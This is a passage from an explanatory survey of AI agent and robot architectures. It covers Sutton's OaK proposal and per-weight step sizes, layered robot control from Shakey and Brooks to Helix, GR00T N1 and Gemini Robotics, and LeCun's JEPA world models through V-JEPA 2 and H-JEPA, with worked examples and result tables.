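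Perception, the policy and the value function have to be fast, and Sutton compares them to System 1. Planning with the transition model is slower and resembles System 2. As in Dyna, the planner simulates outcomes, evaluates them with the value function and adjusts the policy, but it never chooses the next action. This is the main difference from AlphaZero and MuZero, which search before each move. A Dyna-style agent can react immediately, but if someone locks a door, its policy may stay wrong until planning corrects it.

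Sutton acknowledged that the common model omits exploration, curiosity and predictions of anything except reward and the next state. He also acknowledged that all four components should learn, but that he described learning only for the policy, and only in general terms. He left out the subtasks an agent might set itself because, although he considers them important, few other researchers do. Omitting exploration is serious because, as the shortcut maze shows, an agent with all four components working properly can still miss a better route indefinitely.

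### From the Alberta Plan to OaK

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out twelve steps for turning this outline into a working agent. The first six improve learning without a world model, and the next three add models and planning. Step 10 adds subtasks, step 11 is an architecture called Oak, and step 12 uses such an agent to extend the abilities of a person or another agent.

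The plan's main rule is "temporal uniformity", which means that the agent's algorithms work the same way at every moment. The agent acts, learns and does some planning at every step, with no separate training period. This rules out training a network, freezing its weights and then releasing it.

Sutton later presented Oak, now usually written OaK for "options and knowledge", as a separate proposal. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a talk posted by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, describes three distinguishing features. All the architecture's components learn continually. Every learned weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. The agent also keeps inventing new concepts and skills, then plans with them.

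The skills are called options. An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop, such as "go to the lift and wait until it opens". Options let an agent plan in large steps. If the parcel robot chooses an action every second, a three-minute wait for the lift takes one prediction with a model of the whole option, but 180 with an ordinary transition model, whose errors can build up.

OaK creates an option in five stages, illustrated here with the parcel robot and the lift from the earlier example. The lift takes either one minute or seven to reach the third floor. Suppose the ride always takes one minute and the rest is waiting, so the average wait is three minutes.

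1. **Feature.** The robot combines simpler signals from its camera into a new feature that is high when it is beside an open lift. The feature proves useful for predicting reward, so it ranks highly.
2. **Subtask.** The robot sets itself the problem of making the feature high. It still loses one point a minute, but it gets a bonus of, say, ten points for stopping beside an open lift. Keeping the ordinary reward stops it from pursuing the feature at any price.
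3. **Option.** By reinforcement learning, the robot finds a policy for the subtask: drive to the lift, press the button, and stop when the door opens. It can learn this partly from journeys it made for other reasons.
4. **Model.** The robot learns what the option leads to. Starting in the lobby, it ends beside an open lift after an average of three minutes, so the reward on the way is −3.
5. **Planning.** An open lift is one minute from the third-floor hall and three from the office, so its value is −3. The option therefore scores −3 − 3 = −6 from the lobby. The ramp scores −8, and planning shifts the robot's policy towards the lift. The ten-point bonus plays no part in this comparison, because it belongs only to the subtask.

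The robot can now use "beside an open lift" to build further features. OaK also keeps checking whether each element is useful. If planning never benefits from the model of the lift option, OaK deletes the model along with its option and subtask, and gives the space to another feature. Soar also turns the results of problem-solving into reusable knowledge, but its chunks come from impasses and describe what to do in terms the agent already has, whereas OaK is supposed to invent new terms.

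This part of OaK goes furthest beyond existing systems. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that AI had no examples of systems that learn a model and then plan with it, though he allowed that there was probably a counterexample. MuZero is one, and Sutton's 2022 paper cited it. His former student Khurram Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers itself, which is easier to defend.

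### A step size for every weight

When a neural network learns from an example, the step size determines how far each weight moves. With a large step size, a weight adapts quickly, but one unusual example can overwrite earlier learning. Most training methods start from one overall step size that an engineer chooses. The Alberta Plan would replace it with a separate learned step size for each weight.

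Sutton published a method for this in 1992, called IDBD. *Learning to Forget* (2026) sets out its steps for a simple predictor that multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. If δ is the correct answer minus the prediction, the updates are

*β*ᵢ ← *β*ᵢ + θ δ *x*ᵢ *h*ᵢ

*α*ᵢ = exp( *β*ᵢ )

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + *α*ᵢ δ *x*ᵢ

*h*ᵢ ← *h*ᵢ [ 1 − *α*ᵢ *x*ᵢ² ]⁺ + *α*ᵢ δ *x*ᵢ

Here *α*ᵢ is the step size for one weight, θ controls how quickly step sizes change, and *h*ᵢ is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. The plus sign means the bracket counts as zero when its value is negative. The step size rises when the new error pushes the weight in the same direction as its recent changes, because those changes were too small, and falls when the error pushes the other way.

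Suppose the robot is predicting delivery times, and one input is 1 during the lunch hour and 0 otherwise. If the prediction is two minutes too low, with *h* at 0.5 and θ at 0.1, *β* rises by 0.1 and the step size grows by about 11%. The weight of an input unrelated to delivery times would move up and down at random, so that input's step size would tend to shrink. The robot would learn which inputs are relevant as well as what they predict.

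Popular training methods such as Adam and RMSProp also adjust the step size for each weight. But *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) argues that they use rules of thumb that ignore how the adjustment affects the error that training is meant to reduce.

### Oak Lab

On 13 July 2026, Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. The new company is in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In the founding statement, Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

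Oak Lab bases its case for continual learning on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complicated than any agent that no agent can learn everything in advance. An agent must therefore rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), the lab wants its algorithms to learn without storing or replaying data, a stricter condition than Dyna-Q met in the maze. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain.

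Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thought it could become possible in five to ten years. Sutton argued that efficiency doubles every 18 months and so improves about 100-fold in ten years, which would bring an agent that needs 2,000 watts today down to 20. Over five years, the same rate gives only a tenfold improvement, so today's agent would have to run on 200 watts. There is not yet an agent whose power use could be compared with these figures.

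### The missing demonstration

Nobody has shown a complete OaK agent working at scale, and Sutton doesn't claim otherwise. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he said he had no large examples to show mainly because the field lacks reliable continual learning, which he said it had needed for 40 years (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026).

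Neural networks that keep learning tend to fail in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, training on something new damages what the network already knew. In loss of plasticity, a network that has trained for a long time gradually loses the ability to learn. Companies can reduce forgetting by updating a model on large batches of varied data. Javed's example was the code editor Cursor, which pools data from many users to update its autocomplete model. But an agent learning from its own life has only one stream of experience, in which consecutive moments are very similar.

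Instability would do more damage in OaK than in a single network trained for one task, because the later stages depend on the earlier ones. If the robot's "open lift" feature drifts until it also responds to open office doors, the subtask changes with it. The option starts taking the robot to the wrong places, and the option's model no longer matches its behaviour. OaK's pruning might eventually remove the faulty elements, but the robot would plan with them until then.

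Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give each weight its own step size. Most of these would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that needed to change. The other part is to keep adding new units. Ordinary training starts with random weights and gradually loses their variety, so continual backprop, a method Sutton and his collaborators published in *Nature*, regularly adds units with new random weights. Training then shows which of them are useful.

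Small step sizes protect old knowledge, and new units restore the ability to learn. Deciding which units to discard is still hard, because a unit that recognises a fire alarm may contribute nothing for a year and then matter more than any other. The Alberta Plan's open questions include when to drop an old feature and how to choose which one.

Even if both remedies work, they would provide only the continual learning that OaK depends on. They wouldn't show that an agent can invent useful subtasks, or that planning with those subtasks works while everything the planning relies on keeps changing.

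Javed doesn't expect to be able to add these methods to an existing language model, because a network has to learn its step sizes and its knowledge together from the beginning. He also expects results to get worse before they get better, and says this is why large companies won't try. He may be right, but then outsiders could learn little from poor early results about whether the approach is sound. Sutton and Javed were also speaking to a venture capital firm, and Sutton mentioned that they had discussed investment with it that day. The maze experiment isolated the effect of planning by changing only the number of planning steps. A similar test for OaK would run one agent through a long, changing stream of experience with and without its self-made options, and check whether it kept its old skills as it gained new ones.

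## Robot control in layers, from Brooks to two-speed robot models

In Dyna, planning runs in the background so that the agent can always act immediately. Robot builders already faced this need, because people, doors and dropped objects keep moving while a robot's computer works. Their most common solution is to split control into a fast layer that keeps the robot moving safely and a slower one that works out what it should do next. Both layers make decisions, so this split differs from the one between learning and decision-making. In the early robots, neither layer learned its skills from experience.

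### Shakey

The Stanford Research Institute built Shakey between 1966 and 1972. The robot travelled between a few rooms and pushed large blocks in response to typed commands. Its programs turned camera images and other readings into a model made of logical statements about, for example, which room each block was in. A planner called STRIPS searched for a series of actions that would lead from the current state to the goal, and other programs then carried them out. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) recalls that in the mid-1980s most AI researchers still thought a mobile robot should have these three parts, for sensing, planning and execution.

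The weakness of this design is that the world can change while the robot plans. If the parcel robot takes 20 seconds to plan a route down a corridor, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second can cover 28 metres before the robot moves. A more detailed model might improve the plan but would also delay it. Shakey could check the effects of its actions and plan again after a failure, but each new plan meant another wait.

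The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that Shakey worked in specially prepared rooms. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he also argued that the design of computers had steered AI towards particular models of thought, and that intelligence in animals is completely different.

### Brooks's layers of behaviour

Brooks had already proposed an alternative, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). Each layer links sensors to motors and adds a complete behaviour:

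- The lowest layer avoids collisions. It stops the robot if something is directly ahead, and otherwise steers away from nearby objects.
- The next layer makes the robot wander by choosing a new heading every ten seconds or so.
- A third layer looks for distant places and steers towards them.

All the layers run at the same time. Each is made of small, simple modules that exchange short messages. A higher layer can take over part of a lower one by replacing some of its signals, but the lower layer keeps running. If the exploring layer stops working, the robot can still wander without hitting things. Brooks's robot moved around ordinary laboratory areas.

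The robot has no central model to update before it can act, and an engineer can test the lowest layer before adding the next. But higher layers connect to the internal signals of lower ones, so changing a lower layer can disrupt those above it.

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that an intelligent system should consist of parallel "activity producers", each dealing with the world directly through perception and action. A robot that needs to know whether a door is open can look at the door again instead of checking a stored description. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his view that human-level intelligence was then "too complex and little understood to be correctly decomposed". That objection applies to any architecture whose designer chooses the parts in advance, including every design with a separate planner.

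The philosopher David Kirsh replied in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence* with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991). He accepted that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, provided the creature's senses pick out the right features of its surroundings. But some tasks depend on things the creature cannot currently see. Kirsh's examples include predicting what other people will do, taking precautions against a future danger, and working out how many sheets of paper are needed to wrap a package.

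Suppose the parcel robot needs a key card from the lobby to open a door on the third floor. It cannot see from the lobby that the door is locked, so it must remember or predict this. A designer could add a behaviour that always picks up a card, but would then need another behaviour for every similar case. Kirsh argued that concepts also help with learning. A robot with a concept of locked doors can apply what it learned at one door to the others.

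The two disagreed mainly about how much of intelligence works this way. Brooks's robots showed that a machine can get around an office without a central model. But wandering and avoiding obstacles require very little foresight, so the robots could not show that the same method would extend to tasks that depend on it.

### The three-layer compromise

By the late 1990s, many robot builders had combined the two approaches. Gat describes an architecture with a fast controller, a slow planner, and a sequencer between them. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues (1997), in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, describe a similar design called 3T, which they had been developing for eight years. Gat distinguishes the layers by what they store:

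| Layer | What it stores | Example for the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | As little as possible beyond current sensor readings | Follow the corridor and avoid people |
| Sequencer | A record of what has happened so far, and several methods for each task | Get through a door by pushing it, pressing a button or asking for help |
| Planner | A model for predicting the results of actions | Choose between the lift and the ramp |

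The controller stores little because it has to react within a fraction of a second, and old information could cause a wrong move. The planner has time to plan ahead because the other layers keep the robot safe in the meantime.

If a layer cannot deal with a failure, it passes the problem upwards:

1. The controller pushes the door, detects that the robot isn't moving, and reports a failure.
2. The sequencer tries the button and then asks for help.
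3. If no method works, the sequencer reports that the door is blocked. The planner updates its model and finds another route.

This works only if the robot detects its failures. Gat therefore recommends controllers that almost always detect a failure, even if they cannot prevent it. For example, if the wheels slip but the controller counts their turning as progress, the sequencer will never try the button.

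Designers disagreed about which layer should control the others. In 3T, the planner gives the sequencer a plan to carry out, whereas in Gat's architecture, ATLANTIS, the sequencer runs the robot and calls the planner for advice when necessary.

Programmers wrote the skills, methods and planning models by hand. Bonasso and Kortenkamp's *An Intelligent Agent Architecture In Which to Pursue Robot Learning* offered the same kind of three-layer design as a basis for research on learning. But the layers divide decisions by timescale and don't require any part to learn.

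### Helix and GR00T N1

In 2025, several companies revived the division of robot control into slow and fast layers, using neural networks for both. The slow layer is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can interpret a scene and an instruction. Such models contain far more information about everyday objects than anyone could write into a planner, but they are too slow to control a moving hand directly, so a smaller network produces the movements.

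The robot company Figure announced its system, Helix, in February 2025, and the chipmaker NVIDIA released GR00T N1 a month later. Both companies call the slow part System 2 and the fast part System 1.

| | Helix | GR00T N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow part | 7 billion parameters, 7 to 9 updates a second | 1.34 billion parameters, 10 updates a second |
| Fast part | 80 million parameters, 200 actions a second | About 0.9 billion parameters, 120 actions a second |
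| Signal from slow to fast | One list of numbers summarising the scene and instruction | Many lists of numbers, representing parts of the image and instruction |

Helix's slow part produces a new signal eight times a second, or every 125 milliseconds. A hand moving at half a metre a second travels about 6 centimetres in that time. The fast part also receives camera images and adjusts the movement every 5 milliseconds, during which the hand travels only 2.5 millimetres. If a cup starts to slip, the fast part can respond before the next signal arrives.

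Engineers at both companies trained the fast and slow parts together on recorded robot movements, so that errors in the final movement changed the weights of both. This training, rather than either company, determined what the numbers in the signal mean. Figure also added a delay between the two parts during training to match the delay on the real robot. Like MuZero's networks, the parts were trained to work together, though they run at different speeds. An engineer could not simply replace Helix's slow model with another, because the fast part would not have learned to use the new model's signals.

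The company Figure showed two robots working together to put away groceries they had not seen before. The demonstration included no comparison, so it does not show whether a single network could have done the same.

In NVIDIA's tests on a real humanoid, GR00T N1 succeeded in 76.8% of trials, against 46.4% for Diffusion Policy, an earlier method that uses no vision-language model. With a tenth of the training data for those tasks, the figures were 42.6% and 10.2%. But GR00T N1 was also much larger and had already trained on many other robot movements and videos, so it is unclear how much of its advantage came from having two layers.

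The first version of Helix controlled only the upper body. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Figure trained a separate network for walking. Thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties practised at once while being tripped, slipped and shoved, and the finished network then worked on real robots without further tuning. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes three learned layers as a common approach for humanoids: a System 2 that interprets the scene and instruction, a System 1 that produces commands, and a "System 0" that coordinates the body's movements.

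### Gemini Robotics with and without its reasoning model

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics systems also have a slow and a fast model, but the slow one sends instructions in ordinary language. Gemini Robotics-ER, a reasoning model the company introduced in March 2025, could work with a robot's existing controllers or control a robot by writing code. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that when the model controlled a robot itself, it succeeded two to three times as often as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0.

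*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a later pair of models, one for reasoning and one for action. If a person asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the reasoning model looks up the weather forecast and sends instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model turns each instruction into movements. The reasoning model checks whether each step has succeeded and decides when to send the next, so it does the jobs of both the old planner and the old sequencer.

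The team compared the pair with the action model alone on eight long tasks, using two kinds of real two-armed robot. They alternated between the systems on the same equipment to reduce the effect of changes in the robots or their surroundings. Scored by the share of each task completed, the action model alone reached at most 44%, while the pair often reached close to 80%.

This is strong evidence that the action model benefited from a reasoning model. It is weaker evidence that the two must be separate, because the action model was smaller and had been trained mainly on movement. Three of the tasks also needed a web search, which the reasoning model performs. The comparison did not include one large network that could reason, search and move.

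The action model can do some reasoning itself, so a single network can perform some of the sequencer's work. When the model wrote short notes before moving, such as which object to pick up next, it made considerably more progress on multi-step tasks than it did without them. In one run, a bottle slipped out of the robot's right hand and landed near its left, and the model's next note was to pick it up with its left hand.

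The team also kept the action model the same and replaced the reasoning model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special training for robots. They classified the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model could not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
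| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans. Action failures also fell, although the action model had not changed, perhaps because it received clearer or easier instructions. Since the layers communicate in English, the team could swap the reasoning model and read the instructions to see where a task went wrong, neither of which is easy with the list of numbers that Helix passes between its layers.

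The slow layer still has Shakey's problem, but on a shorter timescale. The team found that many models took so long to judge whether a step had succeeded that the robot had already moved on.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* varied only the upper model. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) varied both:

| Reasoning model | Action model | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
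| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GROD-3B | 70.5% | 48.7% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with extra reasoning | GROD-3B | 74.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extra reasoning | GROD-3B | 70.1% | 53.1% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extra reasoning | GROD-3B | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extra reasoning | GROD-1B | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extra reasoning | GROD-1B, fine-tuned with simulation | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% |

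Letting Flash-Lite reason for longer helped, but replacing it with the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. A poor action model hurt performance the most, especially on long tasks, where small differences in reliability compound. A robot that can't retry will complete a nine-step task 63% of the time if each step has a 95% chance of success, but only 13% of the time if each step has an 80% chance.

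A high score on a reasoning test therefore does not by itself show that a model will improve a robot. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) makes the same argument and calls for evidence from the whole system.

### The 96% factory result

In July 2026, Google DeepMind extended its action model to control a humanoid's whole body, "from feet to fingertips" (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). It released a new reasoning model, ER 2, on the same day. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, stress that a robot must reason accurately about space and also think fast enough to keep up with the physical world.

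The company announced another action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. The reasoning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Together, the two models succeeded 96% of the time.

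This shows that a layered system can do useful work in a real factory, but without a reported trial of the action model alone, it's unclear whether the task needed both layers. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind also didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. A 96% score from 1,000 trials would be much better evidence of reliability than the same score from 50.

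### A language model in control of a humanoid

Later that month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general language models could control a humanoid without a specialised action model. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes ten tasks for a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice episodes per task, followed by ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. It could carry over only the notes and code it had written.

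OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All the models together placed only five dishes in the dishwasher rack over 90 episodes, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

As in many language agents, all the learning is in the model's saved files. The test shows that some humanoid tasks no longer need an action model trained on robot movements. Control can still be divided by speed, since a language model can write a program and leave it to carry out the movements. The test did not compare the same model with and without a separate action model, so it can't show whether adding one would have helped with the laundry.

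How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on the control layer beneath it. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

Huh and colleagues used this approach on a real humanoid. They removed the action model and let GPT Astra call a library of skills, including walking to a place, picking up an object and opening a drawer. Each skill returns its result, so the language model can change its next step after a failure. The robot cleared up cartons and coffee bags in a kitchen that was new to it, and fetched medicine from a drawer it had seen earlier. The work demonstrates a design close to 3T, with one language model as both planner and sequencer.

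Speed remains the main argument for a separate fast layer. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models above every dedicated robot model in the company's own index. But the best language model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks in one benchmark with real robots, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing. Playground projects that a completed task could take about 3 minutes and cost $12 within a year if progress continues at the pace of the previous three months. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would still take about 12 minutes.

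## LeCun's six-module agent and its first implementations

The language models that now direct robots learned most of what they know from text. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, argued that much of common sense never appears in text, and proposed an agent that would learn how the physical world works mainly by watching it. In his example, a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already have a world model that predicts that the car will skid if it takes a bend too fast. A self-driving system might need thousands of trials to learn this.

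The paper states a position and reports no experiments. LeCun says almost all of its ideas are old, but he adds a way of fitting them together. Every module is differentiable, which means the agent can calculate how a small change in the module's input would change its output. By chaining these calculations, the agent can work out how to change an action now to lower a cost several steps later.

### The six modules

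| Module | Job | Does it learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings | Yes |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from proposed actions | Yes |
| Cost | Gives each state a number for how bad it is | One part is fixed and the other learns |
| Actor | Proposes actions and sends them to the motors | Its policy learns |
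| Short-term memory | Holds past, current and predicted states, with their costs | Its contents change constantly |
| Configurator | Sets up the other five modules for the task | LeCun left this open |

The cost module adds up two kinds of terms:

*C*(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ *IC*ᵢ(*s*) + Σ *v*ⱼ *TC*ⱼ(*s*)

The *IC* terms form the intrinsic cost, which engineers build in and which stays fixed. For a robot, they might penalise overheating, excessive force on a joint or a low battery. The *TC* terms form the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v* so that the agent focuses on one subgoal at a time.

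The critic is a value function with the sign reversed. To train it, the agent takes a past state from memory and the intrinsic cost it recorded some time later, then reduces the gap between that cost and the critic's prediction. Suppose the parcel robot's battery once fell to 10% at the far end of the building and ran flat 20 minutes later. The intrinsic cost at 10% was still small, but the critic learns to predict a high cost for that state.

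### One decision in each mode

In the reactive mode, which LeCun calls Mode-1, perception turns the camera image into a state and a policy turns the state directly into an action. The agent does not use the world model or the cost module to choose the action. It can still learn from the episode by predicting the next state and correcting the world model when the prediction is wrong.

The planning mode, Mode-2, takes more steps:

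1. Perception estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action in turn.
4. The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds a sequence with a low cost.
6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors. The agent then looks again and makes a new plan.

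For example, suppose the robot is 4 metres from a lift and its wheels slip, so the world model predicts that it will cover only 0.8 metres for each metre commanded. If the cost is the square of the remaining distance, the cost of commanding *a* metres is (4 − 0.8*a*)². The actor first proposes 2 metres, which would leave 2.4 metres to go, for a cost of 5.76. The gradient of the cost is −3.84, so a longer command would lower the cost. With a step size of 0.5, the actor raises the command to 3.92 metres and the cost falls to 0.75. Another step gives 4.61 metres and a cost of 0.10, and further steps approach the correct command of 5 metres. The gradient changes the action while the network's weights stay fixed, whereas training normally uses gradients to change the weights.

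Control engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades. In LeCun's version, the agent learns the world model and part of the cost. He allows for other kinds of search, including tree search, where the cost changes too abruptly for gradients to be useful.

Planning occupies the agent's only world model, so the agent can plan for just one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore suggests training the policy to imitate the planner. Once the planner has found good actions, the policy is adjusted to bring its own actions closer to them. The policy can then act without the planner or give it a better first proposal. AlphaZero similarly trains its policy on search results. In Sutton's four-part agent, planning serves only to train the policy.

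### Predicting representations instead of pixels

No model can predict every pixel of a future video. The leaves on a tree or the ripples on a pond will not move exactly as expected, and a model that tries to draw them spends its capacity on details that no plan needs. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns what the agent has seen, *x*, into a list of numbers called a representation, *s*ₓ. Another encoder does the same for what comes next, *y*. A predictor then estimates the second representation from the first, and the error is

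*E*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *D*( *s*ᵧ, Pred( *s*ₓ, *z* ) )

*D* measures the distance between the actual and predicted representations. The extra input *z* represents anything the past does not determine. When a car approaches a fork in the road, *z* might be 0 if it goes left and 1 if it goes right. The parcel robot could use *z* for the lift's quick and slow trips, which MuZero cannot represent.

MuZero also predicts learned representations, but its training on rewards and values determines what they contain. A JEPA needs no rewards, so it can learn from any video. But it keeps whatever is predictable, whether or not that matters for the task. LeCun suggests adding outputs that predict quantities already known to be relevant.

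A JEPA can also collapse, meaning that both encoders give every input the same representation. The predictor is then always right and the error is zero, but the representation contains no information. One remedy is to train on mismatched pairs as well and raise their error, but LeCun argues that the number of pairs needed can grow exponentially with the size of the representation. He prefers methods that force representations to carry information, such as VICReg, which he and colleagues published in 2021.

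VICReg penalises a representation's components if they don't vary across a batch of inputs or if they are correlated with each other. Suppose each image gets a representation of two numbers. If four images all get (1, 1), neither number varies. If two get (1, 1) and two get (−1, −1), both numbers vary, but the second repeats the first. The representations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) avoid both penalties and distinguish all four images. The input *z* also needs a limit, because a predictor could otherwise copy the whole answer from it.

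### V-JEPA 2: planning with a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a JEPA at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the model predicted the representations of those parts. To prevent collapse, they computed the targets with a second encoder whose weights were a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. Training never adjusted this second encoder directly, so the system could not shift the prediction and the target together towards a constant.

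Internet video does not record what action caused each change. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and the arm's recorded positions. The videos had no rewards or task labels, and some showed failed attempts. This model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how the encoder's representation will change if the arm makes a given movement.

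To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the finished result. The planner looks for the action whose predicted outcome is closest to that picture:

best action = arg min ‖ *P*( *a*; *s*, *z* ) − *z*goal ‖

Here *P* is the predictor, *s* is the arm's position, *z* is the representation of the current image, and *z*goal is the representation of the goal picture. The planner tries 800 random movements, draws the next 800 from around the best of them, and does this ten times. The arm then makes the chosen movement and the planner starts again.

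This took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. The team also tried planning with Cosmos, a video-generation model from NVIDIA. It took 4 minutes per action with a tenth as many samples, or about 150 times as long per sample. Planning the 18 actions of a pick-and-place task took about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. Cosmos never completed that task in 20 trials.

The team also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded demonstrations. They tested both in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory.

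| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% |

This is good evidence that a model trained mostly by watching can support planning on a real robot. But the robot had considerable help with pick-and-place, the longest task. People supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one, and the planner switched from one picture to the next on a fixed timetable. Without the intermediate pictures, a planner that looks one action ahead would not favor reaching for the cup first, because that does not make the scene look more like the goal. Looking further ahead is difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows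 exponentially. The team also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

### H-JEPA: a hierarchy that sets its own subgoals

LeCun's 2022 paper suggested stacking JEPAs so that higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. A commuter, for example, can predict arriving at the station in half an hour without predicting every turn of the steering wheel. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) points out that LeCun's paper gave no concrete training objective or algorithm for such a stack.

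LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. In October 2026, five researchers affiliated with the company published a working version of the stack, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). *H-JEPA* starts from LeWorldModel, a single JEPA that trains its encoder and predictor together on camera images and the robot's actions. LeWorldModel prevents collapse with a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the distribution of representations towards a bell curve in every direction.

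H-JEPA adds up to three more levels. Each has its own encoder and predictor, takes its input from the level below, and uses time steps twice as long. A step lasts 5 moments of simulated time at level 1, then 10, 20 and 40 at the levels above. Zhang and colleagues trained all the levels at once, so that errors in long-range predictions also changed the lower encoders.

Planning starts at the top. The top level looks for a sequence of *H* coarse actions that brings its final predicted state close to the goal *g*:

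best top-level actions = arg min ‖ *ẑ*(*H*) − *g* ‖²

The states it predicts along the way, *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, become subgoals for the level below. That level predicts the results of its own finer actions and uses the upper encoder to convert them into the upper level's representation, which gives *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. It then chooses its actions to match the first *K* subgoals:

best lower-level actions = arg min [ ‖ *p*(*K*) − *q*(*K*) ‖² + β Σ ‖ *p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ ‖² ]

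The sum runs over the subgoals before the last, and β sets their weight. When the agent replans as it moves, *K* is 1, so each level plans only for the next subgoal. The process repeats down to level 1, whose actions go to the motors.

In Visual AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze. LeWorldModel alone succeeded in 18.0% of tasks. Success rose to 39.3% with two levels and 73.3% with three, then fell to 63.3% with four. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The drop at four levels may be due to chance, since the standard error there was 7.7 percentage points. Models with more levels were also trained on fewer clips.

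To test whether the levels needed separate representations, the team trained a control version in which the upper encoders did nothing, so every level predicted and planned in the same representation with different time steps. The control still beat LeWorldModel in all four simulated environments, which shows that dividing the task into shorter stretches helps by itself. On AntMaze, however, the full three-level H-JEPA succeeded almost twice as often as the control. Its advantage was smaller at moving a cube with a robot arm, and the two did about equally well in a set of four rooms and in Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place.

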